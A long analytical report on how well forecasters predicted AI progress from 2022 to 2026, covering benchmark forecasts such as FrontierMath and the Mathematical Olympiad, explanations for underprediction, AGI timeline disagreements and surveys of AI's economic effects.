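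*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that, if METR is right, AI is speeding up AI research five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of this much acceleration below 4%. The scenario had seemed too fast in February, but by November it looked too cautious about one of its central ideas, that AI would speed up AI research.

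### From test scores to the wider economy

Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short AGI timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Much of the forecasting record fits this remark. AI Digest's respondents forecast benchmark scores well, since benchmarks were clearly defined, recent results were available and companies were trying to raise the scores. Expectations about how useful AI would be at work were less reliable, because speeding up a programmer's work doesn't automatically speed up the whole company.

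Someone still has to check the extra code, for example. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites data from 22,000 developers at companies that use the analytics firm Faros AI. Individual developers were getting more done, but code review time, bugs per developer and incidents per change had all grown several times faster. Anthropic staff using the best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but the company's models were improving only about twice as fast as before. METR considers the staff estimates very weak evidence.

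Naam takes this argument further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. In internal OpenAI data, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than *AI 2027* or METR's benchmark trend implied. Naam therefore thinks forecasters should stop extrapolating from benchmarks. But the essay uses little or no data from Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration. Naam and METR may both be right, because METR's finding is mainly about well-defined tasks, and AI can improve very quickly on work that is easy to check and more slowly on other work.

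Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by October 2026. They deserve some credit for this, since a few of AI Digest's respondents had expected trouble in the job market as early as 2025. But their forecast was close to "no change", which is usually accurate for large economies over a year or two.

Revenue doesn't fit Patel's remark, because it depends on customers finding AI useful, yet it grew faster than almost anyone predicted. One reason this growth had no visible effect on GDP is that the $30.4 billion the three companies were earning at the end of 2025 equals only about 0.1% of the American economy. Companies and individuals can also pay for AI while they are still working out how to use it, so sales may rise well before output does.

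AI Digest's respondents and *AI 2027* both overestimated how prominent AI would become in public opinion. The respondents expected the share of Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem to more than quadruple, but it rose by only about half. For *AI 2027*, this was still the largest numerical error as of August 2026. The respondents may have overestimated how much other people share their interests. They may also have paid too little attention to the question, which the polling company Gallup asks every month, since a person who worries about AI can still name inflation as the biggest problem.

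## Why was AI progress underpredicted?

Forecasters underestimated how well AI would do on MATH, MMLU and the Mathematical Olympiad, and later on FrontierMath and famous open problems. People have offered at least seven explanations, mostly after they knew the results. A convincing explanation should also fit the forecasts that were accurate or too high, such as those for SWE-bench Verified in 2025.

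### A habit of expecting little change

Superforecasters earned their title mostly on political questions that closed within months, where "no change" is usually a good forecast. The habit of predicting little change would lead them to underpredict AI progress.

The XPT's results fit this explanation, because its superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and green technology. But many forecasts that were too low still predicted a lot of change. For example, Steinhardt's paid forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 7% to 52% in four years.

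The results of the Metaculus tournament fit less well with the explanation that forecasters habitually expect little change. Participants expected too little progress on benchmarks but too much growth in computing power and research papers. Prieto's analysis for Open Philanthropy found no clear pattern behind the biggest errors. It also found no strong evidence that forecasts about two years ahead were worse than those less than a year ahead, as they should be if this explanation is right.

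By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected slightly faster growth in time horizons than its experts did. The habit may explain why superforecasters trailed the experts in 2022, but not why the experts' forecasts were also too low.

### Straight lines and S-curves

A benchmark score can't fall below 0 or rise above 100%, so scores often follow an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near 100%. Anyone who extends the slow early part in a straight line will underpredict the fast rise that follows.

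A common remedy is to convert the score p into log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and draw the straight line through those instead. Going from 2% to 4% is a gain of 0.7 in log-odds, close to the 0.8 gained by going from 10% to 20%. Going from 10% to 12% gains only 0.2, although it looks the same as going from 2% to 4% on an ordinary chart. Todd hadn't fully appreciated this in early 2025, and gives it as one reason why those forecasts were too low.

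There is some theory behind the remedy. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* (2026) uses a standard statistical model of test results, in which

log-odds of solving a problem = a(θ − b),

where θ is the AI's ability, b is the problem's difficulty, and a is how sharply the problem separates strong AI systems from weak ones. If ability grows steadily, the log-odds of solving each problem grow steadily too. For a whole benchmark, whose problems differ in difficulty, this is only approximately true.

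FrontierMath shows how well the remedy works in practice.

| Date | Best score | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | 2% | −3.9 |
| December 2024 | 24% | −1.2 |
| December 2025 | 40.7% | −0.4 |
| September 2026 | 94% | 2.8 |

In November 2024 there was only one score, so forecasters had no trend to extend. From December they had a trend, and the next table shows what each method would have predicted.

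| Scores used | Date forecast | Straight line | Log-odds | Actual score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November and December 2024 | December 2025 | Over 100% | Almost 100% | 40.7% |
| December 2024 and December 2025 | September 2026 | 53% | 55% | 94% |
| November 2024 and December 2025 | September 2026 | 67% | 89% | 94% |

Neither method was accurate throughout. Both were far too high for 2025 because they treated one month's jump as a monthly rate. For September 2026, the starting point mattered more than the method. With progress measured from December 2024, both methods would have been about 40 points too low. Their forecasts would have been similar because an S-curve is almost straight in the middle. The log-odds method came close only when it started from the 2% score.

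Even that success is partly due to a change in the test. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) describes a new version, released on June 12, 2026, that corrected errors in 42% of the problems. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. The Aggregate Digest (2026), a newsletter that tracks benchmark results, lists the same model at 82.5% on the new one. The correction therefore raised the model's score by about 1.5 in log-odds, roughly half of the rise between December 2025 and September 2026. Subtracting that amount reduces the 94% to about 77%, between the straight-line forecast of 67% and the log-odds forecast of 89%. This adjustment is rough, since the two tests of GPT-5.4 Pro may have used different settings.

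Thinking in S-curves can also make forecasts too high, as it did for SWE-bench Verified, where AI Digest's respondents expected scores to climb quickly until they approached the maximum. In May 2025 an analyst at Epoch AI expected FrontierMath scores to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year, and considered even 75% a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate-level work might get close to 75%. The analyst now thinks that these levels don't very cleanly separate the problems AI can solve from those it can't, and that the forecast gave too much weight to the jump in December 2024.

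Looking at individual problems worked better than either kind of line. In October 2025 the best score on a single run of FrontierMath was 29%, but 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by at least one model, according to Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025). The analysis estimated that even unlimited runs of those models would solve less than 70%. If a model can solve a problem occasionally, a later one can probably solve it reliably, so 57% was a better guide to the following months than 29%. Epoch AI projected a score of 70% in the first half of 2026. Its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that by June the best score was 87% on the corrected problems.

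Some forecasters didn't extend any trend. Epoch AI read explanations from a few dozen of AI Digest's respondents and found that many of those whose forecasts were too low on Cybench, the hacking benchmark, had mainly said that the tasks looked hard. How hard a task looks to a person is a poor predictor of when AI will be able to do it.

### How much does technical knowledge help?

Superforecasters are generalists, and many had no reason to follow AI research before 2022. The XPT's AI experts predicted AI progress more accurately, although some of them may simply have heard about Google's Minerva model sooner.

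The median forecast for OSWorld, a benchmark of simple computer tasks, was almost 13 points too low, perhaps partly because forecasters missed a technical detail. AI can do much of OSWorld with typed commands, without looking at the screen, but Epoch AI suspects that few people knew this at the time. The more cautious of AI Digest's respondents thought that AI would need to be good at interpreting the screen, which language models did poorly.

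However, experts also made large errors. The thousands of researchers in the Expert Survey badly misjudged mathematics, and LEAP's experts gave forecasts much like the superforecasters'. People who know the newest models well make mistakes too. A researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had expected time horizons on software tasks that are cheap and easy to check to be about four times as long as on METR's tasks. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) puts the ratio at about 20 for tasks that need few new ideas.

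The same researcher had made the opposite mistake a year earlier. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes arguments that AI might reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by about August 2025. That didn't happen, and the researcher then forecast steadier progress just before progress sped up. Elliot Glazer, FrontierMath's lead mathematician, was also too optimistic at first. According to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, Glazer expected OpenAI's o3 to "crush the IMO" because it had scored 25% on FrontierMath, but a smaller model with a similar score fell far short of that.

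Technical knowledge therefore seems to help people answer particular questions, such as whether a task requires vision, but it hasn't reliably helped them predict how fast the whole field will move.

### AI progress sped up in 2024

A forecaster can extend a trend correctly and still be wrong because the trend changes. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one index, on which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points per year until April 2024 and about 15 per year afterwards. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a similar but smaller change in METR's time horizons, which began to grow 40% faster in October 2024.

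The usual explanation is the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI released the first of these models in September 2024. In its updated data, Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have improved by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this training.

These figures are large enough to explain a serious forecasting error. The best model in December 2024 scored 142.7, and the best one a year later scored 155.1. At 6 points a year, that improvement would have taken about two years.

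Epoch AI tested whether the acceleration was real by fitting eight kinds of curve to the early part of each record and checking how well they predicted the rest. On three of four measures, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, predicted better than a single line. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves fitted nearly as well, so the exact growth rate remains uncertain.

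The timing suggests that reasoning models may not have caused all of this acceleration. The LessWrong post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* points out that the faster trend in time horizons seems to begin in February or March 2024, about six months before the first reasoning model, and that it includes several non-reasoning models. How fast progress appears also depends on the starting point. The best score on Epoch AI's index barely moved between GPT-4's release in March 2023 (126.2) and February 2024 (126.5), so almost any later progress would look fast by comparison. Developers also made several changes at about the same time, including much more training by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

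Forecasters in early 2025 couldn't know whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was sensible given the evidence but produced forecasts that were too low once the new trend continued. In August 2025 the Redwood researcher thought that o3 might have given time horizons a single boost, after which they would grow at nearly the old rate. The researcher forecast a doubling about every 170 days, or growth of about 4.4 times a year. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, another LessWrong post, puts the recent doubling time at three and a half months, or growth of almost 11 times a year.

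A change in 2024 can't explain earlier errors, though. Minerva beat the MATH forecasts in June 2022, and GPT-4 beat the MMLU forecasts in 2023.

### Results that companies kept to themselves

Some forecasts failed because forecasters lacked results that AI companies already had. One person knew GPT-4's MMLU score months before the public did, and Google and OpenAI had their Olympiad results before the market price reached its lowest point.

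Secrecy also affected FrontierMath. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but Epoch AI needed the company's permission to say so and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. AI Digest's survey had opened three weeks earlier. Its first respondents might have expected a higher score if they had known that a leading AI company had a special interest in the test.

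Companies can also choose which results to publish. Before the 2025 Olympiad, Epoch AI's analyst suspected that Google might release AlphaProof's score only if it was impressive. If companies often do this, published results will be better than the average private result, and forecasts of the average will be too low.

Secrecy matters most for questions that close soon. If companies always published results four months late, an outsider who extended the published trend would still forecast the next published results correctly, because the delay would be the same for past and future results. The forecast would be wrong only if an unpublished result was a sudden jump from the trend. That happened with the Olympiad, but secrecy can't explain why LEAP's experts expected AI to take until the end of 2030 to reach 75% on FrontierMath. OpenAI's gold medal also surprised many of the company's own researchers,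 so insiders weren't always better informed.

### Famous benchmarks become targets

Once a benchmark is well known, companies compete for the highest score on it. Epoch AI notes that some people's job is to raise scores on SWE-bench Verified, which Anthropic often lists first when it announces a model. A forecaster who extrapolates from scores recorded before a benchmark was well known will miss this extra effort.

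The pattern of recent progress supports this explanation. The three measures on which Epoch AI found an acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies have tried to improve their models. A computer can check the answers in both subjects, so developers can train a model on a huge number of attempts. The fourth measure, WeirdML, gives a model five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Companies have paid little attention to this kind of test, and progress on it hasn't sped up. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change would be hard to detect.

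Checkable tasks also let an AI correct its own mistakes, according to Redwood Research's analysis. It can write tests for a piece of software, run them, fix whatever fails and start again. Because it can recover from many bad decisions this way, occasional poor judgment does less harm than it would on a task without clear tests. The Redwood researcher had underestimated the combined effect of easier training and this self-correction.

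Companies might also raise a score without making the model more capable, for example by training it on the test problems. FrontierMath allows a partial check, because OpenAI has all 290 problems in the main set but the solutions to only 237. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. With only 53 problems in the second group, a gap of 10 points could easily be chance. In a separate set of the hardest problems, the model did better on those that OpenAI hadn't seen. Anthropic doesn't have OpenAI's access, yet its Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set in June 2026.

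AI has since done well on problems that no developer could have had solutions to. For a test called First Proof, mathematicians wrote ten new research-level questions. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reports that the best model got six or seven basically right. Competition for high scores probably sped up progress, but the models did gain real mathematical ability.

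Forecasters who took this competition into account weren't always more accurate. AI Digest's respondents expected companies to work hard on SWE-bench Verified, and they overestimated progress on the benchmark.

### Distrust of hype

AI companies profit from excitement about AI, and critics often accuse them of exaggerating. A forecaster who discounts everything the companies say will tend to forecast less progress. When Todd argued in March 2025 that AGI might arrive by 2030, many readers said he had fallen for company leaders' hype, but he now thinks the article was too cautious.

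Hardly anyone has tested how much this attitude affected the forecasts. Some of LEAP's panellists saw high company valuations and the rush to build data centres as a bubble, while others expected AI agents to bring in much more revenue. The Forecasting Research Institute noticed that people with these different views often gave similar forecasts. A person can believe that AI companies are overpriced and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly.

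Respondents to AI Digest's survey also underestimated revenue, by almost half, and distrust of hype can't have been the cause because they were unusually excited about AI.

Some distrust was also justified. OpenAI announced two FrontierMath scores for its o3-mini model, one of 10% or less and one of at least 25%. A reply to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* says that an independent test gave 11% and that there was no public way to reach the higher figure. Glazer's Olympiad forecast would have been better with more scepticism about what o3's score meant.

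### How many separate surprises were there?

Several bad forecasts may have a single cause, such as one unusually strong model, so a long list of them can be weaker evidence of bias than the same number of independent errors. Statisticians adjust for this by using an effective number of questions, which is smaller than the actual number when the errors are positively correlated.

Suppose that n forecasting errors each have variance σ² and that any two have correlation r. The variance of their average is

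σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

For m independent errors it would be σ²/m. The two are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

For the XPT's four main AI questions and a correlation of 0.8, this is 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8) = 4/3.4, or about 1.2.

| Number of questions | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 100 | 3.3 | 1.2 |

More questions hardly help when the correlation is high, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r.

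This is why even a calibrated forecaster can miss several related questions at once. On average, one result in ten should land above the 90th percentile of their forecasts, whether or not the questions are related. With four independent questions, all four results would be that high only once in 10,000 cases. If the errors are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.8, it happens about once in 30.

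Nobody has measured the correlation for the XPT, so the 0.8 is only an illustration, but there are reasons to think the correlation was high. Epoch AI finds that models which do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, perhaps because the tests all measure the same general ability. Different companies' models also tend to solve the same problems. In October 2025 Epoch AI sorted its FrontierMath runs into six groups, mostly by model. Of the 165 problems that any model had solved, 140 were solved in at least two groups.

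But the relevant correlation is between forecasting errors, and it may be lower. In AI Digest's survey, the median forecast was too high on one benchmark, nearly exact on two and too low on two, all in the same year.

Surprises in different years are also more informative than surprises in the same year, because forecasters can learn from the earlier ones. If forecasters had fully taken Minerva's score into account after it became public in 2022, their next errors would have been as likely to be too high as too low. Instead, their forecasts still tended to be too low. Superforecasters and experts who knew about Minerva underestimated MATH and MMLU scores, and LEAP's panel, which knew about three more years of progress, underestimated FrontierMath scores.

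The record probably contains far fewer separate surprises than the number of missed questions suggests. Many of the misses were in mathematics, including MATH, the Olympiad, FrontierMath and the Millennium problem. Forecasters were also sometimes about right, as in the second round of Steinhardt's contest, or too optimistic, as the Redwood researcher was about 2025. There were perhaps three or four partly separate surprises between 2022 and 2026, which suggests a bias but is too few to estimate its size with any confidence.

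### Did the 2025 Olympiad reveal a new ability?

The most famous of these surprises may be weak evidence of new AI capabilities. Epoch AI argued soon after the 2025 Olympiad that the problems happened to suit the AI systems of the time. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 means "brutal". He gave the five problems that the AI systems solved ratings of 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they failed to solve a 50. A typical Olympiad has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. Only one other Olympiad since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or lower.

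AI could already solve problems at that level. Google's Deep Think system had solved one rated 30 in May 2025, and AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 the year before. After the contest, independent testers gave the problems to models that were already public before it. The best model solved the problem rated 25 in one of its four attempts and came fairly close on two others.

The proofs didn't look very creative either. For the easiest problem, a person only needs to notice that one of the lines must run along a side of a triangle, which reduces the problem to a simple case. The AI systems took paragraphs of algebra to make the same reduction. The hardest problem they solved can be solved by just trying the obvious steps.

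Reliability had improved. Each company could submit only one set of answers, and all five proofs were free of logical gaps, although no computer program could check them.

The same systems might well have missed gold with a more typical set of problems. Solving four problems was enough for gold in only three of the past ten contests. The forecasters who thought gold was unlikely in July 2025 were therefore somewhat unlucky. Bad luck is a weaker excuse for the superforecasters who gave gold a 2.3% chance in 2022, because a silver medal would also have been far beyond what AI could do then.

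Epoch AI's argument about the contest still holds in light of later events, but the improvement in reliability now looks more important. Suppose a proof has 30 steps and a single mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the proof 21% of the time. At 99% per step, it will succeed 74% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore make long arguments possible, even if the AI is no more creative.

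In June 2026 AI solved most of the First Proof questions, and that summer two systems got perfect scores at the Olympiad. In September an OpenAI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the company's newest model also scored 98% on FrontierMath's hardest problems. Anyone who concluded from the easy problems of 2025 that AI was near its limit in mathematics would have been badly wrong. Epoch AI didn't draw that conclusion, and said that people would need other tests to find out whether AI was near its limit.

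### Which explanations have direct evidence?

The change in the pace of AI progress is the best-supported explanation, because Epoch AI measured it on several scales and it is large enough to account for many of the errors about 2025 and 2026, though it doesn't explain any of the errors about 2022.

There is also direct evidence that forecasters made mistakes in extending trends. Many of AI Digest's respondents who were too low on Cybench hadn't used the trend at all, according to the reasons they wrote down before they knew the results. Todd's account of misreading small percentages came after the results, but it concerns Todd's own forecasts. Secrecy is well documented for a few questions that were about to close.

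The evidence that forecasters underpredicted progress because companies treated benchmarks as targets is good but indirect. Progress sped up where companies were trying hardest and a computer could check the answers, but nobody has shown that the forecasters whose predictions were too low had overlooked this. In the XPT, experts had an advantage over superforecasters, but later surveys found a much smaller one.

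The habit of expecting little change and the distrust of hype are mostly explanations made in hindsight. LEAP collects written reasons with its forecasts, so researchers could test these explanations by checking whether panellists who mention hype or past rates of change give lower forecasts, and whether they turn out to be less accurate.

Hindsight also makes the results look easier to foresee than they were. GPT-5.4 Pro solved none of the problems in Epoch AI's collection of unsolved mathematics problems when Epoch tested it in March 2026, but six months later AI had solved a Millennium problem.

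## What do forecasters disagree about over ten years and more?

LEAP's median expert expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) in about 2050. *AI 2027* gives roughly even odds that a still more capable kind of AI will arrive before 2028. Different definitions explain part of this gap, but people who use the same definition can still differ by decades. Those who agree on a date may disagree about whether the economy will boom, or whether AI could kill everyone.

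### Dates and definitions

| Forecasters | What would have to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP's experts, spring 2026 | A commercial AI outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median date of 2050 |
| LEAP's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | 80% chance before 2100; if so, median date of 2047 |
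| AI researchers, October 2023 | Unaided machines outperform humans at every possible task | 50% chance by 2047 |
| AI researchers, October 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 50% chance by 2116 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows progress |

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, AGI will count as having arrived for LEAP's question when more than half of the panellists agree that it exists. The answers are therefore forecasts of expert opinion, which may lag behind the technology.

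The experts' date of 2050 also applies only if AGI arrives before 2100, so quoting it without that condition overstates their confidence that AGI will arrive by 2050. On the same condition, they put the chance of AGI at 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065. A person who held all of these median views would give AGI a 20% chance by 2039 (0.8 × 25%), 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, and would reach even odds in about 2057.

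Superforecasters now give AGI a much higher chance by mid-century than they did in 2022. In the XPT that year, their median forecast for AGI was 1% by 2030 and 21% by 2050, while the experts gave 9% by 2030. The forecasts of LEAP's superforecasters now imply a chance of about 40% by 2047. The comparison is rough, because the XPT's question depended on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that AGI existed, and few AI experts answered it.

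Metaculus users expect AGI much sooner than LEAP's panel does. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the site's forecasts have moved from about 50 years away to about five, counting from 2025. These include forecasts on a question that also requires the system to have enough skill with robots to assemble a complicated model car, which LEAP's definition doesn't require.

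Company leaders give some of the earliest dates. In January 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. The same month, OpenAI's Sam Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis said in August 2025 that AGI might be five to ten years away. By October 2026 he expected it within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal.

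These forecasts are hard to score because the leaders rarely define their terms precisely. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's forecast specific enough to be proved false. It gives the company some credit for making a prediction, but argues that the prediction probably won't come true.

### How to get a date of 2027

The AI Futures Project publishes its methods, so outsiders can see which assumptions produce its early dates. In August 2026 its forecasters were mainly trying to predict an "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their favourite method starts with the uplift, U, which is how many times faster AI makes the company's programmers work. It assumes that U − 1 doubles at regular intervals. The waiting time is then

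doubling time × log₂((U at the milestone − 1)/(U today − 1)).

According to the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at the milestone. The uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which requires log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. These take 21 months and end in May 2028. The next table shows what happens if one of these estimates is wrong.

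| Uplift today | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 1.2 | 5 months | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | 10 months | Early 2030 |

An uplift of 1.2 is at the top of the range that Kokotajlo takes from METR's second experiment with programmers. Starting from this much lower figure delays the milestone by only a year, because each doubling takes five months. The doubling time matters more, and Kokotajlo's estimate of it relies partly on surveys of Anthropic's staff, who may overestimate how much AI helps them. If that bias grew over time, it would make the trend look too steep, though a constant bias would have little effect on the estimated growth.

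Two other methods, which extrapolate METR's time horizons and AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates. The forecasters found this encouraging but acknowledged that they might have chosen estimates that confirmed their existing views. One of them had looked at the simple uplift model's results before choosing estimates for the full model.

In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029, meaning that a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. After METR's report on the speedup at Anthropic, all the project's forecasters concluded that this milestone would probably come in 2027. Lifland and colleagues checked the conclusion in several ways.

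| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend recent progress in AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing what to investigate | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own reports | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of research tasks that AI automates at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the full model that match METR's estimate of AI's current effect | February 2027 |

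Most of these methods use data about Anthropic, so those could all be wrong for the same reason. The first three are conservative in one respect, because they leave out any further speedup as AI takes over more of the research.

The project's dates are also conditional on companies moving as fast as technically feasible. The project explicitly adopted this condition only in August, and admitted that its forecasters had not applied it consistently before. LEAP's question has no such condition, so its panellists should allow for regulation, wars and electricity shortages. A person could agree with the project about what is technically possible and still expect AGI later.

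Some people who take METR's evidence seriously do not accept the new dates. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. The blogger argues that METR's report should have surprised people less, because AI companies had been describing their faster pace for months, and warns that a small change in how quickly progress accelerates can shift the forecast date a lot.

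### How wording changes the answer

In the 2023 edition of the Expert Survey, Grace and colleagues found a 69-year gap between researchers' answers to two similar questions. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, but put the same chance of machines being able to automate every occupation at 2116. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

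*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* suggests that the later date for occupations includes the time businesses need to adopt the technology. However, the survey asked when occupations would become automatable, so slow adoption shouldn't affect the answer. The date may be later because "occupation" brings to mind a surgeon or a judge, with all the responsibility of the job, while "task" brings to mind translating a page or writing some code.

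The gap is smaller for the 10% dates. Researchers gave a 10% chance of AI outperforming humans at every task by 2027 and of full automation of occupations by 2037. The 50% dates for tasks and occupations both moved earlier between the 2022 and 2023 editions, with the date for occupations moving by 48 years, but the two remained far apart.

Wording affects forecasts of harm too. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause an outcome as bad as human extinction.

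Summaries can introduce a further error. The Forecasting Research Institute presented the share of LEAP's panel expected to choose "rapid" progress, 23%, as a probability, and later corrected this. The critic who pointed out the error also objected that the question asked which of three scenarios would match reality best. The "rapid" scenario could therefore be chosen even if most of its details, such as AI writing prize-worthy novels and doing years of research in days, did not come true.

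The experts' answer, an expected share of 23%, is compatible with any probability from 0 to 46% that at least half the panel will choose "rapid". The probability would be 46% if there were a 46% chance that exactly half the panel would choose "rapid" and a 54% chance that nobody would, because 0.46 × 50% = 23%. Any higher probability would push the expected share above 23%.

### How important will AI be by 2040?

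LEAP also asks forecasters how AI's effect on society will compare with that of older technologies, which avoids having to define AGI. The scale comes from the forecaster Nate Silver and puts credit cards at level 7, as a "technology of the decade". The table gives the average probabilities from spring 2026.

| AI's importance by 2040 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Level 7 or lower (credit cards) | 30% | 34.5% |
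| Level 8, technology of the century (electricity) | 35% | 34% |
| Level 9, technology of the millennium (agriculture) | 24% | 23% |
| Level 10, technology of the epoch (the rise of humans) | 11% | 8.5% |

The two groups were further apart nine months earlier. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap. The superforecasters' most common first choice changed from "technology of the decade" in 2025 to "technology of the century" in 2026.

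Individual opinions moved more than these averages show. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a full level, and 11% lowered theirs by as much, although everyone had seen the same nine months of news. Some may have drawn different conclusions from it, while others may have forgotten their first answer and given a different number for no particular reason.

### Disagreement and doubt

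A wide range of forecasts can mean that people disagree or that each of them is unsure. Murphy and colleagues separated the two for LEAP with a standard formula:

total variance = average variance within each person's forecast + variance between people's central forecasts.

Suppose one expert expects AI to use 5% of a country's electricity and another expects 9%, and each forecast has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. The average variance within the forecasts is 2² = 4. The central forecasts are each 2 points from their average of 7%, so the variance between them is also 4. Half of the total variance therefore comes from the experts' own uncertainty and half from their disagreement, roughly the same split as in LEAP.

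If a debate brought LEAP's experts to the same central forecasts, about half of the variance would remain. The half that comes from their different central forecasts is still surprisingly large for people who can read the same research. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that even colleagues with similar training, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risks.

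### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

Two people who expect different economic growth may disagree about how capable AI will become, or about how much capable AI will affect growth. Suppose both think growth will be 6% a year if AI progress is rapid and 2% otherwise. If one gives rapid progress a 40% chance and the other 10%, their expected growth rates are 3.6% and 2.4%, and they disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Suppose instead that both give rapid progress a 20% chance and still expect 2% growth without it, but one expects 8% growth with it and the other 3%. Their expected rates are then 3.2% and 2.2%, and the difference comes entirely from how much they think rapid progress would raise growth.

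The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most of the real disagreement was about AI. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* by surveying 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants an average of eight hours.

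Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios for AI's abilities in 2030. In the slow one, AI is a capable assistant that can handle half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the moderate one, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave these scenarios average probabilities of 39%, 47% and 14%. Participants then forecast the American economy as they expected it to be, and again assuming each scenario came true.

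| Group | Expected annual growth, 2045–2049 | If AI progress by 2030 is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% |

No median forecast is close to the growth of about 30% a year that some writers consider possible. Still, an extra percentage point of annual growth adds up. By the study's estimate, the economists' rapid scenario would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than they expect.

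Karger and colleagues then divided up the variance in the economists' forecasts of growth for the five years to 2030. About 84% came from each economist's own uncertainty, 16% from different views of growth within the same scenario, and only 0.3% from different views of how fast AI would progress. The economists therefore seem to disagree mostly about the economy, contrary to Cunningham's claim. In their forecasts of the share of adults who will be working or looking for work in 2050, disagreement accounted for 40% of the variance, almost all of it about outcomes within the same scenario.

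The figure for AI progress is so low partly because economists don't expect AI to affect growth much. Their median forecast for growth to 2030 was 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one. If an economist moves 30 points of probability from the slow scenario to the rapid one, their expected growth rises by 0.3 × 1.3, or about 0.4 points. The middle half of the economists' forecasts within the rapid scenario ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a much larger difference of 1.6 points.

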